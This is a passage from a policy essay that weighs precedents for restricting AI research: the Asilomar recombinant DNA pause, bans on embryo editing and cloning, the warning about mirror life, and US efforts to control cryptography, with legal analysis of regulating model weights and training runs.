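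She doubts that the same people would have shut down their field even if they had strongly suspected it was dangerous. Many of them mainly wanted to avoid outside regulation, and some believed that nobody should ever restrict science. They also tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have found excuses if his own work had been at stake.

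### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The historian Luis Campos organised a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Shortly beforehand, he told Distillations that AI is similarly "super powerful and potentially hazardous", and that people should recover the feeling of a time when experts disagreed and changed their positions. This is good advice about how to deliberate, and biologists have tried to follow it with a 2025 appeal about mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's molecules). But the geneticists could keep their pause because of circumstances that AI developers only partly share.

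The pause was possible partly because the field was small. Eleven signatories could speak for it, and most of its leading figures could fit in a chapel. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that biologists would by then find such a consensus far harder to reach, because there were many more of them and they faced more competition. AI as a whole is a much larger field still, but only a few companies train frontier models. A voluntary pause in the largest training runs might therefore need no more signatures than Berg's letter, though some of the signatories would have to be Chinese.

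The NIH's control over funding has no close equivalent in AI, because private investors pay for frontier models. Even in biology that control did not last. American companies spent slightly less than the federal government on health research in 1986, but by 1995 they spent $18.6 billion to its $13.4 billion. A cloud company has something like the NIH's power, since it can stop renting chips to a customer who breaks the rules. But a developer that owns its chips can keep using them, whereas a biologist has to keep applying for grants. Five large companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and those that train frontier models themselves would be enforcing the rules on their own staff, as Rutter's department was.

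Commercial pressure was weak in 1974. Berg recalled that for five years or more most company laboratories employed nobody who understood the new method. Genentech was founded a year after Asilomar, and the UCSF breach came less than a year after that. AI companies are ahead of the universities and already have products to sell. Company leaders have still called for a slower pace, and OpenAI briefly paused its own training in 2026, so commercial interest doesn't rule out restraint. But the UCSF case suggests that concealment is more tempting once a researcher has something to sell. Fear of legislation pushed the geneticists to act, and it affects AI companies too, now that politicians in Washington and London have proposed a ban.

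The geneticists also knew that the pause would end soon. A meeting was already planned, and they would write the conditions for resuming work themselves. Cook-Deegan compares them to racing drivers, for whom it is one thing to hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, but would have been "quite another to put a permanent governor on the engine". By the time of the meeting, James Watson, who had signed the letter, was calling for the pause to end. The MIRI treaty, by contrast, might keep AI researchers waiting for decades.

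Biologists could also relax their rules with some confidence because each experiment was usually much like the last, so a harmless one was evidence that the next would be safe. AI developers try to make each model more capable than the last, so one model's good behaviour is weaker evidence about its successor. A pause in AI research that ended only when such evidence was convincing could last much longer than anyone agreed to at the start.

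## Embryo editing and mirror life: bans on things biologists could build or soon might

Berg and his colleagues always meant to resume their experiments, so people who want to ban superintelligence permanently need examples of biologists who stopped with no date for starting again. They often cite human cloning and heritable embryo editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit. The Future of Life Institute named both in its 2023 letter as technologies that society had held back. Mirror life, which nobody can make yet, has since become another example. Embryo editing is the best evidence about enforcement, because one scientist has broken the rules and several companies now want to change them.

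### What the law forbids

To edit an embryo, a scientist injects a fertilised egg with molecules that find a chosen piece of DNA and alter it. This has been fairly cheap and easy since the invention of the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012. All of a child's cells descend from the egg, so the child can pass the change on to their own children. An edited embryo can only become a child if a doctor places it in a womb, and most laws on embryo editing apply to that step.

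In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and three colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it. In Britain, a doctor who did this could go to prison for up to ten years, but scientists may edit embryos under licence if they destroy them within 14 days. Canada has the same maximum sentence, and its law also bans such editing in the laboratory.

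The United States has no such criminal law, but Congress has blocked the approval that a company would need. Companies must get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they test a new treatment on people, and federal law prohibits the agency from accepting any application that involves a heritable edit, as the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen explained in an article that Jewish World Review carried. If a company applies anyway, the FDA must treat the application as never received, so the trial cannot legally begin. Congress first put this clause in the agency's budget in 2015 and has to renew it every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

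Americans may still edit embryos in the laboratory if they use private money. Congress has barred federal funding for nearly all research that creates or destroys embryos, so scientists seek other funding. A team at Columbia University paid for its latest experiments with grants from Prague, South Korea, a New York foundation and a genetic testing company. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists has been the main limit on this work in American universities.

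### He Jiankui's secret

Scientists and officials had warned against heritable editing well before anyone tried it. UN News (2015) reported that a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, accepted editing to prevent or treat disease but opposed any change that descendants would inherit. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a third child followed.

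He Jiankui wanted to make children who could not catch HIV. He recruited couples in which the man carried the virus, and used CRISPR to disable a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. This took a hospital, doctors and willing parents, and he misled most of them:

| Who | What he hid |
| --- | --- |
| His university | He had been on unpaid leave since February 2018, and the university said it knew nothing about the work |
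| Ethics reviewers | He used a forged certificate of approval |
| The fertility clinic | China did not allow people with HIV to use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), so other men gave blood samples in the fathers' place |
| Doctors | Some placed the embryos in the womb without knowing that he had edited them |
| The parents | Their consent form described a project to develop an AIDS vaccine |

Several American scientists knew more about He Jiankui's work than the Chinese authorities did. Michael Deem, who had supervised his doctorate at Rice University, was listed as an author on his unpublished paper. Three Stanford academics had discussed his plans with him, though Stanford later cleared them of misconduct. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, learned of a pregnancy by email in April 2018 and replied that he disapproved. None of them told the public, and it was not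 clear whom they should have told. As with the insulin researchers in San Francisco, the people best placed to report a breach were colleagues of the person responsible.

Seven months after that email, on 25 November 2018, Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review revealed the experiment, which he had found in a public Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had entered it only that month, because he wanted to publish his results and needed the work to look official. The Associated Press, which had been preparing its own story with his cooperation, published within hours.

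China had rules against using edited embryos for pregnancy, but breaking them was not a crime in itself. Prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally, since he had no medical licence. At the end of 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

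The rules therefore failed to prevent the births, and the authorities learned of them from the press. A scientist who did not want fame might have stayed hidden much longer. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment in the eight years since. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, talked in 2019 of wanting to, until Russia's health ministry called it premature. The ban has held since its first serious violation, partly because the violation was small. It may have harmed three children, whose health has not been independently checked, but it did not make the next violation any easier.

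### Companies that want to try again

By 2025 investors had become interested in embryo editing. According to NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025), the first company to publicly announce plans for it was Manhattan Project, which soon changed its name to Manhattan Genomics. Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur who had briefly been He Jiankui's partner, founded it with Eriona Hysolli, a geneticist. They planned to start with mice and work up through primates and human cells to embryos, and they said they would edit embryos only to prevent disease. Tie hoped the results would persuade regulators to let the work go further.

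The Independent reported that another start-up, Preventive, has raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and his husband. Katherine Long of The Wall Street Journal told KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that the company was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing was legal. Baylis and her colleagues had listed the Emirates among five countries with exceptions to a prohibition, so the law there may be less clear than Long suggested. Long also reported that executives had privately mentioned an interested couple with a genetic disease. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, denied this and said the company would not bring a baby to term until research showed that the method was safe.

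The Californian company Bootstrap Bio was more ambitious. Its chief executive, Chase Denecke, said on a podcast that preventing illness was not enough and that he wanted to make people's lives better. The company reportedly planned to work in Honduras, and NPR mentions talk of using Próspera, a lightly regulated city on a Honduran island.

Bootstrap Bio has since closed, and Manhattan Genomics stopped work at the end of 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie blamed a conflict between the founders, which Hysolli said was about a company Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands. Nothing in the account suggests that a regulator closed the business. In March 2026 Tie founded a successor, Origin Genomics, which has promised to operate only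 in the United States. She hopes to get round the federal bar through state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use treatments the FDA has not approved. In September the company was still testing its methods on cells in New York (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

### What has held embryo editing back

Law has clearly had some effect, since companies would not be considering Honduras, the Emirates or unusual readings of state law if they could apply to the FDA. But moving abroad does not look very hard. A company needs one permissive country, a fertility clinic and patients who will travel, all of which cost far less than a data centre.

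Stigma has probably mattered as much. In an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a reporter had begun hearing from scientists who secretly favoured a more relaxed attitude to embryo editing, though most were still too timid to say so in public. In 2025, three industry groups for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Their reasons were commercial as well as ethical, since a scandal over edited babies could damage companies that treat existing patients. But stigma can fade. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that the Columbia team may have broken the gentleman's agreement, especially if other scientists now accept its work.

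That work, which the team posted in June 2026, shows that the method still needs much improvement. In 2020, Dieter Egli's group at Columbia used CRISPR to try to repair a mutation that causes blindness in embryos that carried it. About half of the repairs failed, and some embryos lost a whole chromosome. For the new study, the group used base editing, which nicks one strand of DNA and swaps a single genetic letter instead of cutting through both strands. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that the researchers found none of the extensive damage they had seen before. But many embryos became mosaics, in which only some cells carry the change, and embryos stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA rather than as protein.

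Technical difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because He Jiankui went ahead with a cruder tool. Hundreds of fertility laboratories could presumably have copied him if their staff had been equally reckless. The faults in editing give careful scientists a reason to avoid it even if it were legal. Nobody yet knows how many would obey the law if editing were safe.

There is also little money in preventing disease this way, because parents can already have IVF embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If a disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and each parent carries one, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. The chance that four embryos are all affected is one in 256, so a clinic can nearly always find a healthy one. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, told Zimmer that doctors had done IVF safely 15 million times since 1978. Some couples can produce only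 affected embryos, and others produce too few to choose from, but they are a small market.

Far more parents might pay for taller or cleverer children, and their demand would put real pressure on the ban. For now, biology also limits what editing can do. Hundreds or thousands of genes influence such traits, and Egli thinks he could combine perhaps three to five edits in one embryo. Law and stigma have kept reputable scientists from starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but so far editing has been risky and few people have needed it.

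### Human cloning

Human cloning is an even weaker example of restraint. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep by moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg with its own nucleus removed. It took 277 such eggs to get one lamb. Many countries banned human cloning within a few years, and President Clinton barred federal funding for it in 1997. The House of Representatives voted twice for a ban, but the Senate never agreed, mainly because senators disagreed about whether to allow the cloning of embryos for research. UN members split over the same question and adopted only a non-binding declaration.

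No cloned person is known to exist, even though the United States has no federal law against making one and Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018. Advocates of an AI ban can fairly cite this as evidence that people can set a limit and keep to it, though an obvious reply is that hardly anyone wanted to clone a person. Infertile couples could use IVF, donated eggs or donated sperm, none of which carried cloning's high risk of miscarriage and deformity. Cloning has spread where it has customers. A Texas company clones pet dogs for about $50,000, and Argentine polo players ride cloned ponies.

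### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural organisms build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Its molecules would fit each other but not those of ordinary life, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it.

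Scientists warned about the dangers of mirror life in the journal *Science* in 1992, but funders took little notice. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that as late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European agencies supported similar work. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a second warning in *Science*, along with a long technical report. They wrote that mirror bacteria should not be created, even with engineered safety features, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

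The second warning had much more effect, partly because some of its signatories had been trying to make mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had given up her own attempt the year before, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Ireland writes that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria.

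People who attended the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026 the World Health Organization wrote in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* that mirror life had few foreseeable benefits "beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambitions". A month later the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism.

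None of this is binding. Several American funders have said that they will not pay for work aimed at mirror life, but the British government's research agency has only added the subject to its guidance on misuse. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, with chairs from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, is still preparing recommendations for governments. As of 2026, there is a strong consensus against building mirror life among the few people who could have tried, and most experts think it is 10 to 30 years away.

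In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) expect efforts to prevent mirror bacteria to go better than nuclear arms control. Diplomats began discussing atomic weapons after the United States had used them, when other countries already wanted their own. No country has mirror bacteria, and none would lose much by going without them, because chemists can already make mirror molecules for medicines without mirror bacteria. They think an investment of $500 million to $1 billion might bring mirror bacteria sooner, so refusals by large funders matter a good deal. They add that nearly all funders must refuse, or researchers will find another one.

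The danger is still uncertain. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, said in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that some common antibiotics should still work. Critics have also asked who is behind the campaign. Participants at a meeting in Geneva heard that public agencies had funded the early science, while much of the alarm came from philanthropies concerned with existential risk (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)). These doubts are a reason to check the claims, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for experiments that could do so without making anything close to a mirror organism. They are a weak reason to build one in the meantime, because anyone who did would gain so little.

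### Where permitted research should end

Nearly everyone in the debate would allow mirror molecules and forbid mirror organisms. They disagree about what lies between, especially the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins. A mirror version could make useful drugs but would also be a large step toward a mirror cell. WHO notes that some scientists regard building one as a red line. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made one, but told Ireland he could accept it if the makers never put it into a cell.

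Fady wants to start with a moratorium on research aimed directly at mirror life and debate the rest later. This would be easy to agree on, but it would depend on scientists' stated intentions. Someone could complete most of the steps for other reasons, and many biologists are already trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, therefore told BBC Science Focus that the line should not run "just before the final bad outcome". If it did, anyone who crossed it slightly would already have put the world at risk.

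Drawing the line at an earlier stage of research also forbids some work that would have been harmless and useful. One proposal would limit the length of mirror DNA that companies may sell, so that a few genes would stay legal but most of a genome would not. Like a compute threshold, a length limit is attractive because a supplier can measure it without guessing what the customer wants. Another proposal would extend the Biological Weapons Convention to mirror cells.

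### What would carry over to AI

Oehm's advice closely matches the reasoning behind the low compute limit in MIRI's draft treaty. But mirror biology is easier to regulate than AI in one respect, because, as Oehm points out, mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and of little use. In AI, the systems just short of superintelligence would probably be the most valuable products ever sold. A limit set safely below superintelligence would therefore forbid much of what companies and their customers want, including the medical uses that Koonin expects voters to defend.

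Frontier AI also attracts far more money than mirror life. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, about ten times the top of the range that Cuéllar and colleagues think might speed up work on mirror bacteria. A handful of funders can cut off mirror life research by declining to pay for it. To do the same to frontier AI, investors would have to stop funding companies that already earn large revenues.

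An early agreement on superintelligence is still possible because nobody has built it, and the 2024 warning is a reasonable model for reaching one. The warning persuaded people largely because it came from scientists who had wanted to do the work. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorse a ban have some of the same credibility, though a statement from the people who direct those companies' research would have more. There may be little time left to agree. Adam Day of the United Nations University told the meeting in Geneva that governments tend to regulate a technology seriously only after markets have come to depend on it. Markets already depend on the models that lead toward superintelligence.

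Stigma could partly restrain AI research too. It restrains biologists because they depend on each other for jobs, grants and publication, and because most of them think that editing a baby today would be disgraceful. AI researchers also care what their colleagues think, but at present the ones who build the most capable systems are admired and very well paid. A profession's opinion can change, as it did within about a year among scientists trying to make mirror cells, but opinion among AI researchers would have to change in China too.

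Licensing is the most practical biotechnology control to apply to AI. A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui under an ordinary law against unlicensed medicine, although no statute at the time made his experiment a crime. A government that required a licence for large training runs could likewise prosecute someone for training without one, and would not have to prove that the model was superintelligent. The risk of losing a licence could also deter people before they do any harm.

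Bans on embryo editing can be enforced through fertility clinics, and AI has no equivalent. An embryo editor has to find parents, doctors and a hospital, then wait nine months for a single child, who cannot be copied. The operator of a large data centre needs chips, electricity and perhaps a few dozen colleagues. Chip controls could substitute for clinics while a model is being trained, but not once somebody has its weights.

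Each violation is also small because embryo editing happens in clinics, and this is probably the main reason the ban has lasted. Governments discovered He Jiankui's work only after the births, but they could still punish him and tighten the law, and the ban survived. With mirror bacteria that could spread by themselves, or a superintelligence that its makers could not control, the first violation might do harm that no later punishment or law could undo. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to catch violators beforehand, which biologists have a poor record of doing.

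## Cryptography: the attempt to restrict a branch of software

From the 1970s until 2000, the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption through warnings, secrecy orders, export rules and a criminal investigation. This is the closest precedent for a ban on publishing AI methods. Unlike embryo editing, which requires a clinic, cryptography requires only a computer, and its theory can be developed without one.

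### Why governments wanted to hold encryption back

Two people who use an ordinary cipher must agree on a secret key before they can write to each other, a step that public-key cryptography removes. The receiver publishes a number that anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps secret the numbers that unscramble it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described a way to do this in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The receiver picks two prime numbers and publishes only their product, N. To send a number, the sender raises it to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. If the primes are 3 and 5, N is 15, and the message 2 becomes 8, because 2^15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8. The receiver, who knows the primes, can work out that cubing reverses this, since 8 cubed is 512, which leaves a remainder of 2. An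 eavesdropper would have to find the primes, which is easy for 15, but nobody has published a practical way to do it when each prime has hundreds of digits.

The National Security Agency (NSA) reads foreign governments' messages and protects American ones, and both jobs gave it reasons to want cryptography research kept secret. Wallerstein (1982) explained in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that published research could give other countries codes the NSA would struggle to break, and alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. It might also help them attack American codes, which stayed in use for decades. Some American machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. But Wallerstein added that businesses needed encryption to protect their data, so too much secrecy could also damage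 national security.

### A secret that outsiders found for themselves

Cocks was building on an idea that his colleague James Ellis had worked out by 1970. GCHQ kept all of this work secret until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. Diffie accepted that the British had developed their work independently, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported.

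GCHQ's staff kept the method secret for 24 years, but outsiders discovered it independently in less than four. A research ban would also have tried to stop outsiders from looking. But these outsiders were five people with very little equipment, so a ban that deterred 90% of researchers might still have missed them.

### Warnings, secrecy orders and grants

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, planned a symposium that included several papers on the new methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that the society and its speakers might be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act. He worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The agency's director later denied trying to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their students'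 papers so that the universities would support the speakers in court, and the government took no action.

Hellman tried to avoid trouble by asking the NSA which topics to leave alone, but its staff would not tell him. They could hardly have answered without revealing which ideas were important. Officials enforcing an AI research ban would have the same problem, since a public list of forbidden training methods would reveal to everyone abroad which ones were worth trying. MIRI's draft treaty would partly avoid this by listing the techniques that developers may use for its middle tier of training runs.

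The government had more legal power over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that the computer scientist George Davida had invented. Six months later the patent office ordered Davida to disclose the invention only to federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order over a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. After a public outcry, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

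The NSA also tried to influence who funded research. In the summer of 1980 its director wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men apply to the NSA for money instead. The NSF funded both of them, but wanted up to 60 days to review any result that might need to be secret. MIT objected to the wording, which delayed Rivest's grant until September 1981. Grants gave the government much less control over cryptographers than the National Institutes of Health had over geneticists, because the NSA wanted the restraint but the NSF funded the research.

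### Review before publication

In 1980 a nine-member group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and lawyers, including the NSA's general counsel, began to look for a compromise. They considered making every author submit cryptography papers to the NSA, but rejected this, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. Instead they proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, and could ignore the result. Only Davida voted against the plan, fearing that it would lead to compulsory review.

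By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it resolved both cases to the authors' satisfaction. The reviews hardly burdened researchers, and there is little sign that they slowed the field. The NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper, which might report a radical breakthrough and appear before anyone stopped it. It expected this danger to grow as companies hired more cryptographers.

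Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would suit other sciences. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also used cryptography every day, so it could recognise a dangerous result. A reviewer of AI research would face thousands of papers a year, and the important ones would be harder to spot. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer was mainly about machine translation, so a censor looking for steps toward superintelligence could easily have approved it.

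### Export rules and PGP

The government's main tool was the export licence. American law had classed encryption as a munition since the 1950s, and officials interpreted "export" broadly. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) reported that officials had used the rules to restrict academic research even at open meetings inside the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience.

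The rules affected software companies most. To sell a product abroad without long negotiations, they usually had to limit its keys to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer testing a million per second could try them all in 13 days. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle machines at several institutions to break a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days. The version Netscape sold to Americans used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

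Individuals could get round the rules much more easily. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let people use strong public-key encryption on home computers. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to charge Zimmermann with illegal export, then dropped the case in January 1996. The rules exempted printed books, so PGP's supporters later shipped its source code to Europe in print, where volunteers scanned it and rebuilt the program.

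The government also tried to control encryption through hardware. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let police with a court order listen in. The administration gave up on the chip in 1996. Nobody needed it, since software on an ordinary computer could do the same work without the back door. AI developers cannot replace their chips with a free program, which is the main reason the episode is weak evidence about controls on AI chips.

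The export rules delayed strong encryption in the ordinary products that most people used, though they did not delay PGP at all. Companies obeyed because they had offices, investors and many other products to license. Some also kept their criticism of the process to themselves for fear of annoying the officials who decided their applications. The delay in ordinary products gave the NSA most of a decade, from the early 1990s until January 2000, when the Commerce Department removed most restrictions on retail encryption software and published source code.

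Commercial demand did much to end the American export controls on encryption. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American companies complained that foreign competitors could sell it while they could not. France had gone further than the United States by restricting encryption at home as well, but it too relaxed its rules in 1999 to meet the needs of internet commerce. The people who benefited from encryption became too numerous and too useful to refuse, and Koonin would expect the same to happen with AI. But a delay of several years could be useful to people who want only a pause in AI.

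### Two professors in court

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a graduate student at Berkeley. Its source code filled less than four printed pages. The export rules restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which scramble data in a way that nobody can reverse. Snuffle could turn any such function into a cipher, and Bernstein wanted to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish the code, a paper about it, and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and a few months later the department said the paper had never needed a licence.

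A district judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit did too, by two votes to one, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, and this one was unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion, could delay an answer indefinitely, and did not have to defend their decision before a judge. The third judge saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought most people would use the code without reading it.

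This case did not settle that code is speech, though people often cite it as if it did. In September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before that hearing, and the case returned to the district court. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), a press release from Bernstein, recounts that a Justice Department lawyer then promised not to enforce several of the remaining provisions, and the judge dismissed the case. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law blog post, attributes this ending to a government strategy of easing the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. That may be right, although the government also had commercial reasons to loosen them.

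Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but would need one for an electronic copy that included the programs. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules, without deciding whether the old ones were lawful. It also said that national security could outweigh the right to publish code if the government proved that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them.

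### How closely AI resembles cryptography

Anyone who copied PGP could run it on a home computer, whereas training a frontier AI model still takes thousands of chips. The failure to contain encryption is therefore weak evidence that governments could not contain training, but much stronger evidence that they could not contain released model weights.

The American government also left its own citizens free to study and use encryption, and could not stop foreigners from inventing their own. It was trying to keep an advantage in intelligence gathering, and other countries had no reason to help. The attempt to restrict cryptography therefore doesn't show whether a treaty restricting AI research would work if China enforced it too.

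The export directive issued on 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 closely resembled the old encryption rules. It covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). The encryption rules had likewise treated giving code to a foreigner in America as an export. Officials could not use those rules to recall PGP, but Anthropic took both of its closed models offline almost immediately (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

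The directive worked until the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June, after 18 days (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). More than 100 American institutions had regained access to Mythos before then. Officials had meant the directive as a security measure rather than a ban, so its short duration shows only that a government can reverse a shutdown of closed models as easily as it can order one.

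### What American courts might allow

A US law against publishing AI methods would be hardest to defend in court when applied to ordinary papers. The State Department dropped its claim to control Bernstein's paper, and the Ninth Circuit judges wrote that blocking scientific ideas would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". If Congress required researchers to get approval before publishing, the law would need at least clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge. Congress could instead punish researchers after they publish, but courts are also very suspicious of laws that forbid speech because of its subject.

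Courts have suggested an exception for national security, which the government did not invoke against Bernstein. To use it, the government would have to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A paper on cheaper training would probably fail that test today, because it could do harm only after someone with enough chips had spent weeks or months using it. The government's case would become stronger as training became cheaper, but by the time judges allowed censorship, most of the dangerous methods might already be public.

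#### Code and weights

Judges have been more willing to let governments restrict code for what it does than for what it expresses. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York upheld a law against distributing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, although the court accepted that the program was partly speech. The ruling did not make the ban effective, because the program remained easy to find online.

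A newer case concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. In February 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone who claims its protection must show that they are using the particular code to communicate ideas. The court noted that an act can convey an idea without being protected, such as kicking someone in the shins. It ruled against Defense Distributed because the company's complaint did not explain what its files expressed.

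According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances because it confirmed that some code is protected. But the ruling requires much more of them than Junger's case did. The court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In its August petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is protected without further proof of expressiveness. The justices told New Jersey to respond in September, according to Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, but that does not mean they will take the case.

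A ban on releasing model weights would have a fair chance of surviving under the Third Circuit's approach. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are mainly instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to explain ideas to each other. The size of the weights supports his argument, since a one-terabyte model would fill more than 300 million pages at 3,000 characters each, and no one could learn much by reading them. An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they consist of. Researchers who study how models work also exchange weights as scientific evidence, so a court might want an exception for them.

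#### Training

Training is easier to separate from speech. The judges in Bernstein's case contrasted the encryption rules with building permits. A city can require permits from everybody, including a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, because they give officials few chances to censor what the paper prints. A licence for training runs above a compute threshold would be similar, because it would depend on how much computing a developer used, not on what anyone wrote. Congress could also forbid certain experiments on large clusters and still let researchers publish their theories.

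A developer could argue that a model's answers are speech and that training is how a company prepares to speak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press. A court might object to a rule that covered only language models for the same reason, so a threshold for every kind of AI would be easier to defend.

Strong legal protection for finished models might lead to tighter controls on training. In *The Once and Future Fable 5*, Mowshowitz considers a Supreme Court ruling that officials could not restrict any use of a language model once it existed. He thinks such a broad ruling is unlikely, but predicts that the government would respond to it by stopping companies from training sufficiently advanced models. This seems plausible, because officials who could not regulate a dangerous product after its release would have more reason to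 prevent its development.

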